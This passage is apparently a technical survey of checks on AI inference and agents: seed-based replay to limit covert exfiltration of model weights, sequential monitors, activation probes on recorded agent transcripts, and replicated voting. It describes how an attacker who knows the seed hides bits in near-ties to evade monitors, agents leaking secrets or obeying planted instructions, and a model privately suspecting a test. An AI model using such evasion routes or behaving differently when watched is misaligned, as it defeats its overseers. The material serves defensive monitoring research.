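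A blind guess wins with probability 2^(−n). The warden is secure at levels α and ε if

Pr[warden flags an honest response] ≤ α

Pr[attacker wins] − 2^(−n) ≤ ε

Both conditions are necessary, since a warden that flagged every response would stop every theft and also stop the service.

The attacker may control the server's outputs and the customers' prompts. The company still has to trust several other things:

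- **The log** holds every prompt, seed and response. If the intruder could log an honest response and send a different one, the replay would find nothing wrong.
- **The verifier** runs the right model and does not leak the weights itself.
- **The seeds** come from a source that the attacker cannot influence.
- **The choice of responses to check** is unpredictable.
- **Other routes**, such as backups or the timing of responses, are closed.

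In an accountable virtual machine, Bob's signatures let Alice use a log he kept himself. Here, a separate server keeps the log and passes messages between customers and the inference server, much like the trusted device Orochi places in front of a web server.

### How a known seed limits hidden information

Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so one freely chosen token could carry up to log₂(152,000), or about 17 bits. Let A_t be the set of tokens the warden would accept at position t. A response that passes can then carry at most

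log₂|A_1| + log₂|A_2| + …

bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. This limit holds whatever code the attacker uses.

The warden finds the acceptable tokens by estimating how likely an honest server with the same seed is to return each one, allowing for rounding. Rinberg and colleagues give an estimator for each of the two common sampling methods. The estimator for Gumbel-Max sampling gives the chance that small changes in the logits would make the token's total the highest. The estimator for sampling with intervals replaces the shared random draw with a narrow bell curve and measures how much of the curve lies in the token's interval.

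At temperature 1, the refund agent looks up the order if the draw is below 0.637, escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and asks a question if it is between 0.839 and 0.981. Suppose the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the warden accepts any token with a likelihood above 1 per cent:

| Shared draw | Look up | Escalate | Ask a question | Most hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
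| 0.30 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.63 | 76% | 24% | 0% | 1 |

The experiments used only the Gumbel-Max estimator. Two Llama models and two mixture-of-experts Qwen models answered 500 prompts, with up to 500 tokens per answer. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens received the worst possible score, so a threshold on the score alone would either cause too many false alarms or accept almost anything. The classification therefore also uses the token's rank in the raw logits. A badly scoring token is "suspicious" if it ranks in the top eight, in which case it can carry at most three bits, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

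For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this capped hidden information at less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum and flagged fewer than 0.01 per cent of honest tokens as dangerous. The reported slowdown of more than 200 times would stretch a two-day theft to over a year.

### How much the slowdown is worth

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) converts the 0.5 per cent into about 0.1 bits per token. The paper calculates that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could still leak 40 megabits a second. An intruder who controlled every response could copy out a 1 TB model in under three days at that rate, compared with about 20 minutes at 17 bits per token.

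The factor of 200 also depends on a generous baseline of 17 bits per token. An attacker could reach that rate only by sending gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. In the Token-DiFR tests, natural text from Qwen3-8B had about half a bit of unpredictability per token, so a cap of 0.1 bits would slow an attacker limited to natural text by a factor of about five. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models.

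The cap assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter limit for an accomplice without the seed. This limit is slightly more than 0.02 bits per token if 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens. The proof also assumes that the intruder has little time to search for responses with unusually many near-ties. The company could enforce this by requiring a minimum output speed. An attacker who chose prompts that produce more near-ties could still exceed 0.02 bits per token.

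The company could also make the server choose between acceptable tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Bitwise identical inference would leave only one acceptable token at each position. The company would still need the log and the replay to detect a server that ignored the rule.

### Pooling weak evidence

If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent per token would give a 500-token response about a 5 per cent chance of containing a false alarm, and 250 such responses would almost certainly contain several. Rinberg and colleagues let the company decide how to combine the scores.

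*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, the policy raised a false alarm in 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams of 250 responses.

Their own monitor collects evidence across responses. It records whether a response contains a mismatch at a position where the verifier's top two totals are far apart, since rounding rarely swaps those. From a trusted period, it estimates an upper limit q on how often honest responses do this. The evidence starts at 1, and each response multiplies it by

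1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a clean response halves it. On honest traffic the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Four mismatches in a row would take it from 1 to 915.

The monitor runs this calculation for seven gap sizes, averages the results, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, provided the prompts and serving software stay like those in the trusted period.

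In the tests, no honest stream set off the monitor. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. Attackers who knew the seed could keep their changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The table shows one setting of that attack:

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 responses |
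|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.018 | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.024 | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.017 | 0% |

The last two models use a mixture of experts, and their honest runs mismatch more often at wide gaps, which makes an attacker's mismatches harder to distinguish. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor still detected no leaks at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 of the responses in the test. Slow leaks therefore matter much more for small secrets than for model weights.

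### Random numbers that fall out of step

All these checks assume that the server and the verifier use the same random number at each position. Rinberg and colleagues describe how this can fail in Ollama, a program for running models. If only one token remains after Ollama removes the unlikely ones, it picks that token without drawing a random number. A verifier that draws one anyway is then one number ahead for the rest of the response.

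Suppose the next two random numbers are 0.60 and 0.95, and only one token remains at the first position. The server skips the draw there, but the verifier draws 0.60. At the second position, where the agent chooses its action, the server draws 0.60 and the agent looks up the order. The verifier draws 0.95, so its replay produces a question to the customer instead. Forcing the recorded tokens does not fix this, because the generators remain one draw apart even when the text matches.

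An honest server then looks like one with the wrong seed and triggers false alarms. Loosening the threshold to stop these alarms would enlarge the set of acceptable tokens and let more information out. Computing each random number from the seed and the token's position is safer, because a skipped draw then cannot shift the later ones. According to Rinberg and colleagues, vLLM does not have Ollama's problem.

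### How much to replay

The company can save money by replaying only a random sample. Suppose it checks a fraction p of all responses, k of them are bad, and it recognises every bad one it checks. Each bad response escapes with probability 1 − p, so Cankaya's formula for random checks applies with the roles of p and k swapped. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share checked | 1 bad response | 10 | 100 | 300 |
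|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a check recognises a bad response only with probability r, the chance of catching each bad response falls from p to p × r. With r at one half, checking 1 per cent of responses gives a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 bad responses, compared with 95 per cent if checks always recognise them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a tenth of responses are bad and a check recognises only 1 per cent of the bad responses it examines. About 3,000 checks still give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, however many responses the service sends in total.

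Sampling works well against weight theft because the thief needs so many responses. Even if each token carried 17 bits of the weights, stealing a 1 TB model would take nearly a billion responses of 500 tokens. A company that replayed one response in 10,000 would check over 90,000 of them. An attacker who stays under the warden's limit avoids obvious alarms but needs about 160 billion responses.

The monitor must check more responses when each bad one provides only weak evidence. If 1 per cent of responses are bad, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that checking 460 gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one bad response. For the same chance of including at least 100, so that it can pool their scores, the monitor must check 12,460.

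*SciCheck* (2026) tested the same arithmetic on forged records of AI training. The verifier re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of each record. No forgery passed when the forger had invented half the segments, but 31 to 49 per cent passed, depending on the model, when the forger had invented a tenth. For the model with the highest rate, 22 of 45 forgeries passed, and in 21 of those the sample had missed every invented segment.

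### When one act matters

If an intruder changes a single response so that the refund agent pays out a large sum, a company that replays 1 per cent of responses has a 99 per cent chance of missing the change. Collecting more traffic does not help, because only one response is bad. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proves a similar result for tampering with model files. The number of random checks needed grows in proportion to N/m, where N is the number of units in the file and m is the number altered. If one unit is altered, a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires checking 95 per cent of the file.

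Random checks can still deter someone who expects to be punished if caught. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that being caught once permanently destroys a provider's reputation, so even a modest risk of detection may discourage cheating. Rinberg and colleagues add the condition that the attacker must not be able to achieve their whole goal in one action. Stealing a terabyte meets that condition, but sending a short password or deleting a database does not.

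An overseer of an agent should therefore choose which responses to replay by their consequences as well as at random. If an agent produces a million responses, of which 2,000 request a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider, replaying all 2,000 and 1 per cent of the rest takes 11,980 replays, or about 1.2 per cent of the total. Replay can prevent harm only if it finishes before the action runs, for instance as one of the votes in LogAct. The overseer also has to recognise which actions are dangerous, and a harmful series of ordinary-looking steps could get only random checks.

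Even replaying every response leaves a gap at near-ties. In the example with a draw of 0.63, the warden accepts both looking up the order and escalating. An intruder who picks between them leaks at most one bit, but that choice determines the agent's action. If the near-tie were between refusing and paying, the intruder could cause the payment and still pass the check. A limit measured in bits per token therefore protects large files much better than individual decisions. For high-stakes actions, the overseer could ask a person about near-ties even when the replay matches.

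## Re-running a transcript to read a model's internal activations

A replay that matches the record shows which model produced an agent's words, but not what the model was computing when it chose to pay instead of refuse. Researchers look for clues to this in the model's activations. An auditor who was absent during the run can recover them later by re-running the transcript.

As with the KV cache, the weights and the token history determine the activations. The seed and temperature affected which tokens were sampled, but the transcript already records those tokens. One forward pass over the recorded tokens therefore gives the activations of every layer at every position, up to rounding and any mismatch between prefill and decode.

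Recomputing activations also saves a lot of storage. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each produces 8,192 bytes of activations per token. For a transcript of 20,000 tokens, that comes to about 5.2 GB, whereas the tokens themselves fit in 80 KB.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested whether recomputed state is good enough for monitoring. Their monitors are small trained additions to a model that answer a yes-or-no question about the exchange it has just processed. The researchers trained some monitors on KV caches from live runs of Qwen3-14B and others on caches rebuilt from the recorded tokens. The two groups performed almost identically. Conditions were favourable because the model's answers were one token long and the batch size, software and number format were kept the same.

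### Probes on a recorded agent

The most common tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) applies probes to recorded conversations between two agents. One agent holds a secret, such as a password for deploying software, that its operator has told it never to share. The other agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in.

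Outside companies ran the models, so Raghav could not read the activations live and instead saved every prompt and ran each one once through the publicly available weights, without generating any text. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the agent's next output would contain the secret.

On new conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. It also flagged 5.5 per cent of the model calls in conversations where the agent never gave in. Jev, a commercial model that reads the text and answers yes-or-no questions, caught 10 leaks at a similar false-alarm rate.

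Most of the probe's advantage over Jev came from training on labelled examples, not from the activations. Raghav trained a simple text classifier, which looks only at which words appear, on the same examples. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe and 0.75 for Jev.

The probe also gave little advance warning. When Raghav trained it to predict whether a conversation would ever end in a leak, its AUC was 0.53, close to chance, so an investigator could not use it to find an early turning point in the conversation.

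Raghav also re-ran saved prompts that had led to leaks, after changing the operator's rule to allow sharing. The median change in the probe's score was zero, so the probe seems to detect that the agent is about to disclose something, whether or not the rules forbid it.

### What activations add to the text

Unless someone altered the activations during the run, they contain no information that isn't already in the weights and tokens. A probe can still be useful, because the model has already processed the text in ways that a separate reader would have to learn. How useful it is depends on the question.

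*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with planted malicious instructions. Qwen2.5-7B followed the planted instruction in 141 of 240 attacked runs and ignored it in the other 99. Sinha fed the prompts back into the model and read its activations at points before it chose a tool.

Sinha trained the first probe to separate unsafe runs from all other runs, including ones with no attack. It raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe runs, but also in all 99 where the agent ignored the planted instruction, because it had mostly learned to detect the planted text. Sinha then trained another probe on attacked runs only, so that it had to predict whether the agent would obey. This probe had an AUC of 0.853, and a text classifier trained on the same runs had 0.855. When Sinha asked the model to predict whether it would obey, the AUC was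 only 0.615.

Activations may add more when a model's text gives no sign of what an auditor is looking for. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that turns activations into sentences. A frozen copy of the model produces an activation, a second copy writes an explanation of it, and a third tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. Training favours explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

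Anthropic used the method on a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail. In one transcript, Claude never said it suspected a test, but the explanations of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This matters to an auditor because a model that suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

These explanations can be wrong. Sinha applied a published version of the method to a run in which a user asked about a yoga class, and one explanation mentioned a savings balance that appeared nowhere in the task. Probes for unstated suspicion are also unreliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten, and the best had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below chance on a different one.

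Anthropic also monitors activations on a larger scale. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, has a section on monitoring activations across transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in that report, describes sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features such as "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation". Features like these could help a reviewer choose which transcripts to read.

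### When rounding changes a verdict

Replay changes activations slightly, which matters if a probe's score is close to its threshold. Suppose a probe reads two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, and raises an alarm above 1.00. In both cases below, rounding lowers the first activation by 0.01:

| | Activations | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close case, original run | 1.50, 0.99 | 1.01 | Yes |
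| Close case, replay | 1.49, 0.99 | 0.99 | No |
| Clear case, original run | 2.50, 0.99 | 3.01 | Yes |
| Clear case, replay | 2.49, 0.99 | 2.99 | Yes |

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often this happens by training 768 probes on three models to classify film reviews and spam messages, then varying the batch size and number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by 0.5 to 1.3 per cent, similar to the shift in the example.

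When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076 per cent of their verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. When they read tokens the model had generated, the result depended on whether the two runs had produced the same text:

| Position the probe read | Verdicts that changed, same text | Verdicts that changed, different text |
|---|---|---|
| Generated token 5 | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 0.13% | 7.48% |
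| Generated token 20 | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Forcing the recorded tokens keeps the text the same, and at the rates in the middle column, about 12 to 15 verdicts in 10,000 would change. A free re-run risks the much higher rates in the last column, because the probe may then be classifying a different response.

A probe's overall accuracy does not show many of these changes, because verdicts that become wrong and verdicts that become right cancel out. At token 20, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, although 2.76 per cent of all verdicts changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of 201,960 verdicts changed when only the batch size differed.

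The rates could be higher when auditing agents. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because their cases are harder and more scores fall near the threshold. The study also compared decode with decode, whereas an auditor usually compares decode with prefill. When Sinha ran an early set of 60 cases on a different type of chip, the probe's results changed on two borderline cases. An auditor should therefore report the score as well as the verdict, and treat a score very close to the threshold as undecided.

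### What the auditor needs to keep

The recovered activations are valid only if the auditor gives the model exactly the input it originally processed. The safest record of that input is the list of token IDs, since the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

The list must include any reasoning the model wrote but did not show to the user. Raghav also tested a probe on gpt-oss-20b, which reasons privately before it answers. The probe read the activations over this reasoning, but in 25 of 146 leaks the saved response contained no reasoning, so there was nothing to read. Some harnesses also drop old reasoning from later prompts, and the auditor then has to replay each prompt separately.

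The input also includes the system prompt and the chat format, which marks where each message begins and ends. Raghav had to rebuild the format from saved messages. The rebuilt prompt was within one token of the original length in 6,598 of 6,672 requests for gpt-oss-20b's main provider, but in only 18 of 313 for a second provider.

Oldfield and colleagues measured how much a monitor loses when the input differs from the original. Their models judged whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitors had to work out whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The table gives their AUC:

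| What the monitor read | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original exchange | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Same exchange with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Same text in a different chat format | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Changing the format reduced the monitors' performance slightly, and changing the wording reduced it more. But the researchers trained a separate monitor for each condition. Performance could drop further if an auditor applies a monitor trained on original exchanges to an altered transcript.

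The auditor also needs the exact weights, including any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a model. Some adapters apply to only part of a conversation, so the log should record where each one starts. Suppose a weight is 2, an adapter adds 0.5 to it, and the input is 4. Multiplying the weight by the input gives 8 before the adapter starts and 10 afterwards, but a replay that applies the adapter from the beginning gives 10 throughout.

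Engineers sometimes change a model's activations directly while it runs, for example to steer its behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues added or subtracted a fixed vector inside Qwen3-14B to test whether a monitor could detect such a change. The text didn't show which they had done, but monitors that read the altered state could distinguish the two cases. A replay from the tokens alone would omit the vector and produce the same activations in both cases. The log therefore needs to include the vector, its strength, and the layer and positions where the engineers applied it.

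Finally, the auditor must end each prompt at the point the model had reached. Some of Sinha's early prompts included the tool call that the probe was supposed to predict, which made the results look better than they were.

If the provider saved activation fingerprints during the run, as Karvonen and colleagues propose, the auditor can check whether the recovered activations match them.

### Reading activations live or later

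Reading activations during the run takes less compute than replaying the transcript later, because a replay needs another prefill pass to recompute them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperformed language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a probe that detects when an agent's reasoning is breaking down, with no measured added delay.

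A live reading can also prevent harm. In Raghav's set-up, the score at the end of the prompt would be ready before the agent wrote its next word. *The cognitive companion* lists three possible responses to an alarm: adding guidance to the agent's context, alerting a person, or rewriting the task automatically. A replay can prevent harm only if the agent's action is delayed until the replay has finished.

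Frequent live alarms are disruptive if each one stops the agent. Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5 per cent of calls in harmless conversations, but a conversation contains many calls, so 59 per cent of conversations where the agent never gave in had at least one alarm. A stricter threshold halted about one in twenty of these conversations, but caught only 26 per cent of the conversations with a leak.

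An auditor working after the run can use the more sensitive threshold, because a false alarm only takes up review time. The auditor can also examine layers that nobody read during the run, or apply a probe developed since then. Like a seed-based check, re-running the transcript requires access to the model's weights.

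## Replicas that vote on what an agent should do

An overseer could run several copies of an agent at once and allow an action only if enough of them choose it. This checks the action before it happens, whereas an auditor who re-runs a transcript examines one agent after it has acted. Classical replication treats disagreement between copies as a fault, but copies of an agent that samples its outputs may disagree even when all of them work correctly.

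Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić compared ways to replicate non-deterministic programs in *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (2016). They were working on blockchains, which are ledgers that several organisations maintain together. Each organisation runs the same programs on its own machines, and any difference in the outputs splits the ledger into conflicting versions.

### Byzantine faults and the 3f + 1 rule

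Cachin and colleagues assume that up to f of the n replicas have Byzantine faults and may send conflicting messages to different replicas. They require n > 3f, so a group needs at least four replicas to tolerate one Byzantine fault.

The rule n > 3f follows from how replicas agree on the log. Up to f faulty replicas may never answer, so the others have to proceed once n − f replicas support a decision. Any two groups of n − f replicas have at least n − 2f replicas in common. To prevent the two groups from reaching conflicting decisions, at least one shared replica must be honest, since an honest replica never supports both. This requires n − 2f > f, or n > 3f.

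The bank account example shows how voting can fail with only three replicas, where a decision needs two votes. Suppose C is faulty and sends A a vote for "deposit, then fee" but sends B a vote for "fee, then deposit". A and B each count two votes, but for different orders, so their balances end at 135 and 140. With four replicas, a decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two replicas, and at least one of those is not faulty.

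Running 3f + 1 copies of a large model is expensive, and LogAct runs only one agent.

### Filtering out results that differ

Cachin and colleagues' first protocol, Sieve, treats the program as a black box. A leader sends a request to every replica. Each replica runs it provisionally and returns a signed hash of the result. The leader waits for 2f + 1 replies and checks whether f + 1 of them match, since at least one of those must come from an honest replica. If they do, every replica adopts that result. Otherwise, the replicas drop the request and return to their earlier state.

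Sieve suits programs that almost always give the same result. Its designers write that it "would not work for replicating probabilistic functions", which include agents that sample their tokens. If two copies with separate random numbers chose the same token 95 per cent of the time, their 100-token responses would match exactly with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

Comparing only the actions reduces mismatches, but not enough. If three copies of the refund agent sample independently from the probabilities at temperature 1, at least two of them choose the same action 86 per cent of the time. In the other 14 per cent of cases, Sieve would drop the customer's request even though no copy was faulty. Sieve works better for an agent if the copies share a seed and use repeatable kernels, because mismatches are then rare.

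### Letting a leader choose

In the leader approach, one replica, the leader, runs the request, makes all the random choices and sends the result to the other replicas, the followers, with evidence of how it reached that result. The followers accept the result only if the program could have produced it from the current state. For a program that uses random numbers, the evidence can be the numbers the leader drew. If the leader keeps sending invalid results or stops responding, the followers replace it.

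This approach carries over best to a sampled model. The leader generates a response and sends the tokens and the seed to the followers. Each follower checks the tokens against the seed in one prefill pass, as in Token-DiFR, then adds them to its own history so that all the copies continue from the same text.

Developers must change the program to record its random choices, which is easier for an agent's harness than for a blockchain program written by someone else. Even so, Hyperledger Fabric, the blockchain platform for which Cachin and colleagues built Sieve, had switched to a leader design by November 2016.

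### Random numbers that nobody should know in advance

A shared seed is enough for replicas that trust one another. But a faulty replica could leak the seed, and an outsider could then predict every later choice. Cachin and colleagues therefore treat secret randomness separately.

The Mastercrypt protocol uses a verifiable random function. The leader combines a secret key with a label for the request, such as its position in the log, to compute a random number and a proof that the number is correct. Each label has only one valid number, which the other replicas can check but cannot predict.

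For an agent, this would stop a leader from trying seeds until the model picks a refund. But the leader can still compute its own numbers in advance. If it controls the order of requests, it could delay a customer's message until the next number favours a refund. Cachin and colleagues also describe threshold cryptography, in which the replicas generate the number together from f + 1 separate shares, so no single replica can learn it early.

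### Agents that negotiate

These protocols are ordinary software, and they treat the model's output only as data to compare. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking to one another.

Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents sent one another a proposed number and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another.

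Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without any disruptive agents, in groups of 4, 8 and 16:

| | Games that ended in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

A few lines of code would solve this version of the game in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. Qwen3-14B agents agreed in 75.4 per cent of games when the prompt did not mention disruptive agents. Warning them that there might be some, although there were none, reduced this to 59.1 per cent.

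The researchers then added between one and four disruptive agents to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one disruptor made the rate of successful agreement collapse. The disruptors rarely caused a false agreement, and most failed games ran out of time. For an agent that issues refunds, a stalled decision is safer than a wrong payment, but an attacker who controls one voter could still stop the service.

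The disruptors followed a single strategy and had to send everyone the same message, so a stronger attacker could do more damage. But both models are small, and larger ones may negotiate better. An overseer has little reason to depend on negotiation between agents, because ordinary software can collect and count their votes.

### Replicating beliefs instead of bits

Another option is to let the replicas differ in wording as long as they agree in meaning. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose giving every replica an identical log of evidence while allowing each to keep its own summaries, plans and conclusions. The replicas still need ordinary consensus to agree on the log. Two replicas A and B count as compatible if

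d(E(A), E(B)) ≤ ε

where E extracts the practical meaning of a replica's state, d measures the distance between two meanings, and ε is the largest distance allowed. E could be a set of policy rules, a trained classifier or a human reviewer. A majority of validators must approve an action before it runs, and they check afterwards that the replicas' beliefs are still compatible.

The system stores each belief with the evidence and earlier beliefs behind it, so that it can remove a false belief and everything derived from it. In an example from He and Yu, an agent wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and shuts it down. If engineers restart the database but leave the belief in place, the agent will shut it down again.

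A tolerance gives a weaker guarantee than equality, because A can be compatible with B, and B with C, without A being compatible with C. This happens if ε is 0.1 and the three replicas are at 0, 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale of meaning. The result also depends on how well E captures what matters. If E compares texts by general similarity, "pay 80" and "pay 800" may count as nearly the same.

He and Yu prove that the replicas stay close on average if each shared update multiplies the distance between them by at most γ, a number below 1, and new errors add at most δ. The average distance then settles at or below

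δ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.8 and δ at 0.02, the limit is 0.1. The paper acknowledges that language models do not generally meet the condition on γ, and that an update can push replicas further apart. Its evidence is one recorded simulation with five replicas, in which removing false beliefs cut repeated mistakes from 6.4 to 0.15 per failure. The paper states that this does not validate the method experimentally.

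### The arithmetic of majority voting

Voting can also correct a model's own mistakes if the voters make different ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that divides a task into small steps and runs each step five times, on different models where possible. Software groups answers with similar meanings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has less than 60 per cent of the votes, the system adds voters, up to 13.

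Suppose each of five voters is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. A wrong majority needs at least three errors:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00116

If five voters are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, or 43 times less often than a single voter. If the five are identical deterministic replicas, however, they always vote the same way, so the majority is still wrong 5 per cent of the time.

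Patel and colleagues also give a formula for cases in between. With p for one voter's error rate, P for the error rate of the majority when voters are independent, and ρ for the correlation between errors, the majority is wrong with probability of at most

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

The table applies this to their own estimates of the correlation, along with the two extremes:

| Five voters | Correlation | Wrong majority |
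|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.12% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| One model, sampled at temperature 0.7 | 0.18 | 1.0% |
| One model, without this variation | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| Identical deterministic replicas | 1 | 5% |

Adding voters reduces only the first part of the formula. At a correlation of 0.08, the second part stays at 0.4 per cent, or 4,000 errors per million, but Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million with up to 13 voters. They also claim that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, at which their formula gives an error rate of 4.95 per cent. The formula gives the worst case, so the true rate could be lower, but the formula supports neither claim.

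By Schneider's rule, 2f + 1 voters can outvote f wrong answers if a trusted program sends them all the same question and counts the votes. This is a better justification for using 2f + 1 voters instead of 3f + 1 than the argument that a model's error resembles a crash, because a crashed replica gives no answer, whereas a mistaken model gives a wrong one. However, the overseer then has to trust the program that counts the votes.

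### Programs that fail together

Engineers tested the assumption of independent errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson tested this method in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

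Programs written by separate teams can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each program fails on a random half of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails 0.5 per cent of the time. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on 0.0025 per cent of them, but they do so on 0.25 per cent, a hundred times as often.

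Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They generated 69 programs using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

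Many of these programs shared a mistake in geometry. Under the specification, they had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they computed the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 1, while the circle through them has a radius of about 5.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, the single-program average is 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

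Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what independent errors would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so an overseer who gives one model five different prompts should not count on getting five independent votes.

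### Shared errors between language models

Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Replacing less accurate models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

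The same problem affects a model that judges another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. A monitor from a different company can therefore approve a bad refund because it makes the same mistake as the agent that proposed it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasts of 568 events. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event gives every forecaster who thought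 it unlikely a large error.

These studies mostly cover models that have since been replaced, and none measures how often agents make the same bad decision about an action. They still give good reason to measure the correlation between voters on the task at hand before relying on a majority.

### What identical and diverse replicas can detect

Identical replicas can expose tampering and hardware faults. Different models can expose bad judgement, but only where their judgement differs.

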